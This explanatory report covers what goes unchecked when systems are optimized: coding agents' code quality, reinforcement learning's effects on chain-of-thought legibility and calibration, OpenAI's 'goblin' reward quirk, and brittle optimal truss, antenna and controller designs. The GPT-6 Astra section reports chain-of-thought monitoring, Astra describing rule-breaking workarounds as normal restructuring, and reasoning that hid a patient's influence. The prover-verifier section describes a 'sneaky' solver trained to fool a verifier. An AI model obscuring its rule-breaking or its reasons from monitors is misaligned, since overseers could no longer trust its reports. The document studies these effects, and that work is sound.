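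Several newer benchmarks are meant to grade what the tests leave out. The company Cognition wrote the tasks for its FrontierCode benchmark with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent about 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each submission gets a weighted score on a list of criteria, but scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that even the most capable models struggled with the benchmark. Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

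Snorkel AI (2026) reports similar difficulty on Senior SWE-Bench, which counts what the company calls tasteful solutions. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced tasteful solutions to 33 tasks (34.7%). The three models had only 13 of these tasks in common, and at least one model succeeded on 55, more than half of the benchmark. The 34.7% score alone doesn't show how many of the other solutions worked but lacked taste, so it isn't an updated measurement of METR's gap.

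### Code that an agent keeps extending

Without a reviewer to reject it, a poor patch stays in the code, and the next change has to build on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) studies this with 36 problems divided into a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, an agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to support JavaScript and C++, then to match patterns in the structure of the code, and finally to handle three more languages. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests.

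Orlanski and colleagues measure two unchecked properties. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is about how the program's logic is distributed. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which for a simple function is one more than the number of decisions in it. Each function has a mass equal to

complexity × √(number of lines),

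and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has four functions, each with 4 decisions and 25 lines. Each function has a complexity of 5 and a mass of 5 × 5 = 25, and the program's erosion is 0. If the same code is in a single function, that function has 16 decisions and 100 lines, so its complexity is 17, its mass is 170 and the program's erosion is 1. The program still does the same thing, but anyone who wants to change one part now has to read all of it. The measure is also sensitive to its cutoff, because a function whose complexity rises from 10 to 11 goes from not counting to counting in full.

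Erosion rose as the problem progressed in 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options instead of creating a shared helper.

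Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose (0.44 against 0.19) and 2.0 times as eroded (0.68 against 0.34). Erosion also rose less often in the human projects (53% of them). The patterns used to detect wasteful code came partly from observing agents, which could make human code look better than it is. But those patterns can't explain the growth in verbosity, because they hardly became more frequent as the agents worked, while duplication almost doubled.

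The comparison of growth rates is less reliable. Verbosity grew by 1.4 percentage points per checkpoint in the agents' code and by a median of 0.2 points between sampled versions of the human projects. But each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the change between two versions of a human project might be a feature or a one-line correction. The human projects are also older, and people chose to keep maintaining them, whereas the agents started from scratch.

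A bigger complication is that most of the agents' code didn't pass. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem. This standard includes all the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed the new tests at 28.1% of the checkpoints and the core tests at 66.8%. The core tests cover what the specification explicitly describes. Still, the figures for erosion and verbosity mostly describe programs outside the valid set. They show how agents write when they aim for working code, rather than how selecting for passing tests affects the code.

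The results for successive models vary as well.

| Model | Checkpoints passed in full | Erosion | Verbosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
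| Human projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

OpenAI's models became more accurate and tidier, while Anthropic's became slightly messier without passing more. The model that passed most often also had the lowest erosion and verbosity, so training for correctness doesn't always make code worse in these respects. OpenAI may have trained its models for code quality as well, or the tidier code may have been easier for the agent to extend correctly. The benchmark can't separate these explanations, because it tests finished models and doesn't select any of their outputs.

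### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues also told three of the OpenAI models to avoid specific kinds of verbose and over-engineered code. With this prompt, verbosity was 28% to 36% lower, depending on the model, and erosion was 34% to 58% lower. The paper's abstract says that such instructions reduce initial verbosity and erosion by up to a third, which is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion. Elsewhere, the paper gives a maximum reduction in erosion of 62%.

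The instructions improved the code's initial quality more than they slowed its decline. Quality still fell by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 ended a typical problem with better code than it began with. One possible reason is that the agent builds on its own earlier code at every checkpoint, and adding another branch to an existing function remains the easiest way to add a feature.

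Much of the erosion evidently wasn't needed to pass the tests. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 with the new prompt, while its pass rate on the core tests fell by only 3.6 points. The prompt may still make the code less correct. GPT-5.5's strict pass rate, the share of checkpoints it passed in full, dropped from 14.8% to 9.2%, or from 29 checkpoints to 18, although GPT-5.3 Codex's did not fall. The figures without the prompt come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the drop. A second prompt, with an instruction to write a plan first, also improved quality and lowered the strict pass rate of all three models. The two prompts raised the cost of each checkpoint by 12% on average.

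### After the merge

Studies of projects where agents already work have found less severe problems than the benchmark did. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents with human developers on measures such as error-prone patterns, maintainability and how much of the code later changed. On several measures, the agents differed more from one another than from the humans. This fits METR's finding about GPT-5 and the spread in the table above, and it suggests that how a company trains and sets up its agent matters a good deal.

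*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 pull requests from agents after projects merged them. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agent changes would. The study is observational, and people may give agents different work from what they do themselves. In about 70% of cases the same agent supplied the fix, so some of the extra work didn't fall to people.

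The changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when the projects merged them. Within a project, the best warning sign was the number of commits, or saved steps, in the change. All of the changes had already passed whatever tests and review the projects required, so the faulty ones differed mostly in ways that those checks didn't measure.

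## What happens to a language model's reasoning and prose when only the answer or a score is rewarded?

A language model usually writes out its working, called its chain of thought, before it answers a mathematics problem. RLVR typically rewards only the final answer, so the length, language and clarity of the working are unchecked properties. Unlike the comments in a program, which are also unchecked, the working can affect the answer, because each word the model generates depends on the words before it. Training for correct answers can therefore change the working directly as well as through accidental correlations.

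### Solutions that people struggled to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of this at OpenAI, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They started with a GPT-4-family model that already wrote readable solutions because its training data included derivations written by people. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems. A program compared each final answer with the known one, and the reward did not depend on the steps, apart from a small KL penalty.

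The model became very good at the problems. Its solutions also grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. At about 8,000 training steps, its accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The solutions came from the model before training and after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage, so that someone who simply trusted the model would not seem to judge better as the model improved. The full experiment, which included the models described below, collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people.

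People could reliably judge whether solutions written before training were correct. They were noticeably less accurate and slower at judging the trained model's solutions, though the paper shows the size of the decline only in graphs. The decline was greatest on questions the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

Some of this decline may be due to length alone. A solution that works through a problem three times takes longer to read, so a 45-second limit would lower accuracy even if every line were clear. The experiment doesn't separate length from obscurity, and it used only one set of fairly easy problems.

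Here, a second or third attempt at the same problem may have made the final answer more reliable, and extra length was not penalized until the output reached the limit. In Tan's experiment with Dafny, by contrast, outputs became shorter because one line often satisfied a weak contract. A reward for correctness can therefore make outputs longer or shorter, depending on what helps them pass.

### Training for checkability

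Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions readable by adding a second, much smaller language model, the verifier. Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The solver then earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier learns from both kinds of solution, which makes it harder to fool.

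The reward that worked best starts with the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the other solutions in the batch. In the helpful role, a solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. Any solution that scores below average earns −1, even if it is correct, so a correct but unconvincing solution earns less than a convincing wrong one. A version of the reward that put correctness first led to less stable progress.

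By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge solutions from before training. The model also solved substantially more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They think they may have overestimated it, because their model had to solve and explain each problem in the same text, whereas one model could solve the problem and another explain the solution. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, while the solutions were still readable, but they knew of no principled way to choose when.

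The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solver's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable. Asked for the age of a girl's father, which should be 45, a solver from this training repeatedly wrote that it would introduce useful concepts and notations, then concluded that somebody paid 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the solver produced strong performance but poor legibility. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. Still, these runs show that the verifier's approval can fail as a proxy for what people can follow.

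### Mixed languages

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was one of the first open ones. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), it was rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The model learned to reflect on its work and try other approaches, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

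DeepSeek dealt with this in its next model, R1, by also training on example solutions and adding a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test of that reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model's reasoning gradually became less consistent in language during training. Adding it kept consistency stable, with about the same results in mathematics and slightly worse results in coding.

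The slight loss in coding has at least two possible explanations: switching languages may help the model think, or adding a second goal may leave less of the training signal for the first. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports the first explanation. When its experiments forced models to reason in Latin or Chinese characters, their answers to questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese improved. Models have usually seen far more text in English and Chinese, so they may well reason better in those languages. If so, a reward for correct answers would favour switching to them, even when the person who asked the question can't read the reasoning.

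However, *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) tracked models' reasoning during reinforcement learning and found that it reverted to the language that dominated their original training data, and that performance in languages with little data fell severely. This study followed further training, whereas the experiments with scripts changed how finished models reasoned, so both results can hold. But they make it hard to say in general that a model switches languages because doing so works better.

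### How illegible was R1?

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported that R1 and some other reasoning models also produced text that nobody could follow, unlike mixed languages, which are readable to someone who knows them. Jose asked R1 each of 100 difficult science questions three times, without the usual multiple-choice options, and had GPT-4o score the reasoning for illegibility. R1's average illegibility score was 4.30, and many of its chains of thought contained gibberish.

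R1's weights are public, so many companies host it, and Jose had used a host called Targon. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with another host, Novita, and got very different results.

| Host | Average illegibility | Illegibility of 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targon | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
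| Novita | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

(The remaining answers were partially correct.) None of the chains of thought from Novita scored above 5, and nostalgebraist found none that were meaningfully illegible. Since Novita's copy also answered more questions correctly, Targon's copy was probably faulty. Most of the gibberish would then come from how Targon ran the model, not from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek itself no longer offers R1, so nobody can compare either copy with an official one.

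Jose found this convincing and agreed that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He also said that the grader had given high scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. He still thinks the models got some use out of the illegible text. He also thinks his results for Qwen, another family of models, may depend less on the host, though he isn't confident about that.

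The corrected results don't show what a reward for correct answers does on its own, because R1 had also been trained on readable examples. Companies often don't disclose whether they have done the same, so a readable chain of thought is weak evidence that outcome rewards don't affect readability.

### Residue, compression or computation

Strange text in a chain of thought has three main explanations. It may be useless text that training reinforces along with the rest of a successful attempt. It may be compressed reasoning, which omits what a human reader would need but is still enough for the model to use. Or the tokens may help the model compute in a way that ordinary prose would not.

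Editing the strange text can help distinguish these explanations. If the text is residue, deleting it should leave the answers as accurate as before. If it is compressed reasoning, deleting it should make the answers worse, but replacing it with a plain version of the same steps should not. If the strange tokens themselves help, replacing them with a plain version should also make the answers worse. A commenter on *exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests that one model could pass through all three stages. It would first produce gibberish by accident, then use it in ways that plain text could replace, and eventually depend on it. Experiments at different stages of training would then seem to contradict each other.

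The evidence from R1 counts only weakly against the third explanation. On questions where the reasoning from Targon had an average illegibility of at least 7, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's answers to the same questions. So the gibberish didn't help R1 do better than it could with readable reasoning. It might still have been better than no reasoning at all, as Jose pointed out and nostalgebraist agreed, but nobody tested this. A fault in Targon's copy could also have caused both the gibberish and the wrong answers. Jose separately sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found almost no overall relation between legibility and correctness. The two were related on many individual questions, positively on some and negatively on others.

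A length penalty changes which of these kinds of text can remain after training. Developers often deduct a little reward for each token because long reasoning is expensive to run. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer, loses 0.001 for each token, and writes 200 tokens with 90% accuracy. Its average reward is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. If 120 of those tokens only help a human reader, deleting them raises the reward to 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82. Halving the remaining 80 might lower accuracy to 80%, for a reward of 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76, so the 80-token version gets the highest reward of the three. Without the penalty, the 200-token and 80-token versions would get the same reward.

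The exchange argument also applies here, with length as the shared resource. The length penalty removes residue, which makes the text easier to read, but it also removes explanations and favours compression, which make it harder. Overall, the text could become easier or harder to read, as with the shortened Lean proofs. Tokens that the model needs for its computation remain, however strange they look, as long as the reward they add by raising accuracy exceeds the penalty for their length.

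### Shorter reasoning in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main change is that Astra writes less. The overview reports no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary text on another subject.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company measured this. Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, Astra received a hint, and the monitor had to say whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or all of these.

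When the monitor could see only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the average gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and often left out evidence the monitor needed. More of Astra's chains of thought were also empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, and in several tests it largely closed.

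A smaller part of the gap was due to wording. In coding tasks that Astra could complete only by breaking a rule, it often described its workaround as normal restructuring of the code, while Sol described bypassing the rule more openly. OpenAI calls Astra's wording somewhat less legible but doesn't consider it proof of deliberate concealment. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, yet its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, but its final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. Overall, a monitor given only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol, while one also given the reasoning generally did worse.

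These tests don't measure how well people can read the reasoning, because the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card does include some samples. In one, GPT-5.5 begins a physics question with "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction". The grammar is clipped, but anyone can understand it. The question is about unstable particles that travel at nearly the speed of light. A third of them reach a detector when their Lorentz factor, which measures how much their internal clocks slow down, is 20. What factor would let two-thirds reach it? Sol's working ends with a single calculation:

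20 × ln(3) ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2) ≈ 54.2.

The share that arrives is e^(−k/γ), where γ is the Lorentz factor and k is a constant. When γ = 20, a third arrive, so k = 20 × ln(3). For two-thirds to arrive, k/γ must equal ln(3/2), which gives Sol's formula. A physicist can reconstruct these steps, but many other readers can't. Leaving them out looks like compression, but the prompt had also told the models to alternate upper-case and lower-case letters, and Sol may have switched to symbols to avoid doing so.

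Astra also seems to need less written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning before answering, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. If the model no longer needs to write down a step to get the right answer, rewarding the answer does nothing to preserve that step. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training. But Astra and Sol differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward as Kirchner and colleagues' experiment did.

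### Stated confidence

A model can also give a confidence level with its answer, but a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong doesn't depend on it. This reward encourages guessing, because an answer of "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer, while even a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it with a right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs to make some questions uncertain. They then prompted the model to state its confidence, which this training had never required. To calculate its calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model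 that always states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

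Ordinary reinforcement learning improved calibration on HotpotQA and worsened it on the six other sets of questions, although the paper's abstract says that it hurts calibration. A rise in the model's confidence can explain both results. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By that calculation, average confidence rose from about 93% to about 100% on both HotpotQA and the other tasks. Calibration error still fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 percentage points, but it rose on the other tasks because accuracy hardly changed. The trained model's confidence also distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, as one would expect if that confidence was almost always about 100%. Training on mathematics problems produced a similar pattern, with calibration error falling from 0.39 to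 0.26 on mathematics and rising from 0.45 to 0.49 on other tasks.

Damani and colleagues then included confidence in the reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, their reward is

c − (q − c)².

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model claims certainty, it earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average, because the penalty is 1 whenever the answer is wrong. If it states 60%, it earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. In general, the model does best by stating the true probability p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward contained only the penalty term, the model could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%.

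The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with accuracy less than one percentage point lower. Asking the model rewarded only for correct answers to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The miscalibration persisted because the original reward did nothing to correct it, not because accuracy required it. Even with the new reward, the error on the other tasks was 0.21, so the improvement only partly carried over to questions unlike those in training.

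### Goblins

A reward can change a model's prose even when the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors, and it traces the causes in unusual detail. The case shows how a reward can change a property that nobody is tracking, but it isn't evidence about verification, because no correctness check caused the change.

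Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. OpenAI noticed this in November 2025 while investigating complaints that the model was too familiar with users, but the numbers didn't seem alarming. Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that most came from the "Nerdy" personality, a setting users could choose. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many of these mentions as responses in other styles.

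The instructions for the personality specified playful language, which explains some of this. The rest seems to have come from training. OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without them. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of creatures, but they evidently accompanied the playfulness that the reward was meant to encourage.

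OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training the mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The habit then spread further through reused data. Developers often train models to imitate outputs produced during earlier reinforcement learning. Some of these outputs mentioned goblins, so imitating them made goblins more likely in the next set of outputs. OpenAI found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Language mixing may spread in a similar way, since *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found more of it in models trained on R1's outputs than in the models they were based on.

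OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered such mentions out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

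## Why are designs that are optimal on paper often brittle?

A design is brittle if it meets its specification under the checked conditions but fails when those conditions change slightly. In a bridge or an aircraft's control system, the unchecked property may be the ability to cope with conditions that nobody simulated. Losing that ability can do more harm than stray mentions of goblins in a chatbot's prose.

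Engineers usually include margins, such as a thicker bar than the calculation requires or a brace for a load that may never occur. Each margin uses material or reduces performance, so by the exchange argument a thorough optimizer removes any margin that the check doesn't reward. The best solution also tends to lie at a corner of the feasible region, where a tiny error in the wrong direction violates a limit.

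This explains why optimal designs tend to have no slack, but not how badly they fail. Some violate a limit only slightly, while others collapse.

### A truss for one load

A truss is a frame of thin elastic bars that meet at joints called nodes, as in many bridges and cranes. *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1997) starts from a standard design problem. The engineer supplies the possible nodes, a load and a fixed total volume of material, and the optimizer allocates the material among the possible bars, leaving many with none. It minimizes compliance, which is the force multiplied by the distance that the loaded nodes move under it, so lower compliance means a stiffer truss.

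Their smallest example has six nodes, two of them fixed. The optimal truss has five bars and a compliance of 16.000. One bar is connected to the rest at only one end, so it can swing freely. The design load acts exactly along this bar and doesn't make it swing. Even the slightest force in any other direction makes the bar swing, and the calculated compliance is then infinite.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then optimized the truss again, this time minimizing its worst compliance under a range of loads that included stray forces a tenth as large as the design load. The new truss has three extra bars, which together use about 3.5% of the material. Its compliance under the design load is 16.148, so leaving out those bars had made the first truss less than 1% stiffer under that load.

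A larger example is a bracket, fixed along its left side, that carries a weight at the middle of its right side. The nodes form a 9 × 9 grid with 2,040 possible bars. The optimal truss's compliance under the weight is scaled to 1. A force only 0.5% as large, applied at a badly chosen node, raises the compliance above 8.4. Since compliance is force times movement, this small force moves its node more than 1,680 times as far as the weight moves the loaded node. A real truss would collapse long before moving that far, but the calculated movement is so large because almost nothing holds the node in place in that direction.

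Doubling a force also doubles the movement, so compliance grows with the square of the force. A stray force of 10% is 20 times as large as one of 0.5%, which makes the compliance 400 times as high, or more than 3,360. This is the figure that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, report for the same bracket. The robust version has a compliance of 1.0024 under the design load and at most 1.03 when stray forces of up to 10% are allowed. (The 1998 paper gives 1.003 for the second figure.)

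Making a design robust sometimes requires giving up more than this. The 1997 paper also covers frames shaped like pyramids with their tops cut off. Some had to resist a single load that twists the top, while others had to resist several forces that act at different times. The wider set of loads in the table adds stray forces up to 30% as large as the design loads, and combinations of the design loads. All figures are relative to the ordinary optimum under its own design loads.

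| Frame | Ordinary optimum, wider set of loads | Robust design, design loads | Robust design, wider set of loads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 sides, one load | 67.8 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 4 sides, one load | 109.9 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 5 sides, one load | 24.6 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 3 sides, several loads | 1.27 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 sides, several loads | 37.7 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 5 sides, several loads | 1.69 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

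With one load, the ordinary and robust frames have the same bars and differ mainly in the thickness of the horizontal bars around the top. In the three-sided frame, these bars use 0.0012% of the material in the ordinary design and about 0.1% in the robust one, which accounts for the difference between 67.8 and 1.003.

When the specification included several loads, two of the three ordinary designs were already fairly stable because it covered more directions. Making the five-sided frame robust raised its compliance under the design loads by 56% but lowered the worst case only from 1.69 to 1.56. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski say it is hard to tell whether the ordinary or the robust design is better for these frames.

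### Small errors in the data

An optimal design can also fail because the numbers describing the problem are slightly wrong. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) illustrates this with PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from the public NETLIB collection of test problems. One constraint requires a sum to be at least 23.387. In the optimal solution, one term contributes about +104,958 and seven others total about −104,935, leaving the sum exactly at the limit.

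The seven negative terms have coefficients such as 8.598819, which probably describe measured properties of some process and are unlikely to be known to seven digits. If each of these coefficients is actually 0.1% larger, the negative terms grow by about 105, and the sum falls short of the required 23.387 by 450% of that amount. Errors are rarely all in the worst direction, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also tried 1,000 sets of random errors of up to 0.1%. The constraint failed in half of them, as expected for a solution with no slack, and in 18% the shortfall was more than 150% of the requirement.

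These percentages look so large partly because the requirement is a small difference between large quantities. A shortfall of 105 is only 0.1% of the amounts on each side. Whether that matters depends on what the constraint represents. A slightly overspent budget would usually be tolerable. But in a chemical plant, an example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 1998 paper, each stage can use only what earlier stages have produced, and a plan that breaks this rule can stop the whole process.

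To find out how common the problem is, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested 90 NETLIB problems. They randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01%. They left coefficients in equality constraints unchanged, along with simple fractions, which probably reflect a problem's structure rather than a measurement. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original optimal solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50%. In six of those the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%.

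So most of the optimal solutions were not badly brittle by this standard. The count also depends on the researchers' guess, based on the digits, about which coefficients are uncertain. But errors of only one part in 10,000 were enough to cause the 13 failures, and few industrial measurements are that accurate.

The failures were also largely avoidable, because solutions that tolerate errors of 0.1% were less than 1% worse than the optimum in every problem. In the 1998 paper, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski attribute this to the large set of nearly optimal solutions that practical problems often have. An ordinary solver returns a point on the boundary of that set, where a small change in the data can make the solution very bad. Points well inside the set are almost as good and much more stable.

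### Large terms that cancel

PILOT4's solution was fragile because it balanced large quantities against each other. An antenna example in *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) shows how optimization can produce such a balance. The antenna has 40 concentric rings, each with an adjustable weight that amplifies its signal. Its response should be between 0.9 and 1 within 13 degrees of vertical, and as small as possible beyond 20 degrees. With the optimal weights, the response beyond 20 degrees never exceeds 0.018.

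Real amplifiers can't reproduce these weights exactly. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski changed each weight at random by up to 0.1%, the largest unwanted response in 100 trials ranged from 97 to 536. The intended signal is at most 1, so the antenna was useless.

Errors of at most 0.1% can add up to 536 only if the rings' separate contributions total more than 500,000 in absolute value. On paper, these contributions cancelled almost perfectly. The specification covered only their sum, so the size of the weights went unchecked. Larger weights evidently let the contributions cancel more precisely, and nothing in the problem penalized them.

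A robust antenna design that allows for errors of 0.1% has an unwanted response of 0.065 on paper, more than three times the optimum of 0.018, which no built antenna could achieve. The robust design's response stays at about 0.065 with those errors and rises only to 0.071 with errors of 2%.

### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

A controller, such as an autopilot, measures a system and adjusts an input to keep it on course. In one standard method, the linear-quadratic regulator, the engineer models the system and minimizes a combination of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. If the controller can measure the system's complete state, it is guaranteed to stay stable even when the actuator (the motor or valve that carries out its commands) is only a little more than half as strong as the model assumes, or any number of times stronger.

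Real sensors are noisy and don't measure everything, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which uses the model to make the best estimate of the state from the available measurements. The controller and the filter are each optimal, and so is their combination, known as LQG control. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this combination has no guaranteed margin.

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let m be the actuator's true strength divided by its assumed strength, so that m = 1 if the model is right. The system can be stable only if

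1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0,

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Here q is the weight that the designer gives to keeping deviations small, and σ is the assumed intensity of the disturbances. If q and σ are both 60, then d = f = 10, and the two conditions require m to be below 1.01 and above 0.92. An actuator 1% stronger than expected therefore makes the system unstable. If q and σ are both 9,996, then d = f = 102, and an excess of only 0.01% is enough. Since q and σ can be as large as the designer likes, the margin can be as small as one likes.

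The filter removes the guarantee because it predicts the state from an assumed actuator strength. If that assumption is wrong, the controller responds to an estimate that doesn't match the system. Penalizing small deviations more heavily makes the controller more aggressive and leaves less room for such a mismatch.

One counterexample rules out a guarantee, but it is weak evidence about typical LQG controllers. This example is awkward because, even with q and σ close to zero, the system tolerates an actuator at most about 6% stronger or 12.5% weaker than assumed. The outcome also depends on how the disturbance enters the system. If the designer instead models it as entering at the actuator, and designs the filter for an enormous disturbance, the same system tolerates an actuator anywhere from about half to more than 100 times its assumed strength. The filter is then no longer optimal for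 the real noise, so the designer trades some performance on paper for a wider margin. Doyle suggested this kind of remedy in the original paper.

Robust control, the practice of designing for a range of possible systems instead of a single model, developed partly in reaction to such weaknesses. By the time *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) appeared, the distinction between the two fields had effectively disappeared, because robust designs were themselves produced by optimization.

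### A dispute about fragile controllers

A controller designed to tolerate some errors can still be fragile to errors its designers didn't consider. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, examined controllers from several modern design methods, including methods meant to tolerate errors in the model of the system. These methods assumed that the controller itself would be exact, and in the paper's examples, vanishingly small changes to the controller's coefficients made the system unstable.

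Other control engineers disputed this. In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Makila objected that the problem was already well known and that the examples were poorly chosen. He also thought engineers could easily fix the problem by optimizing a different criterion or implementing the controller differently. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all of these points in their reply.

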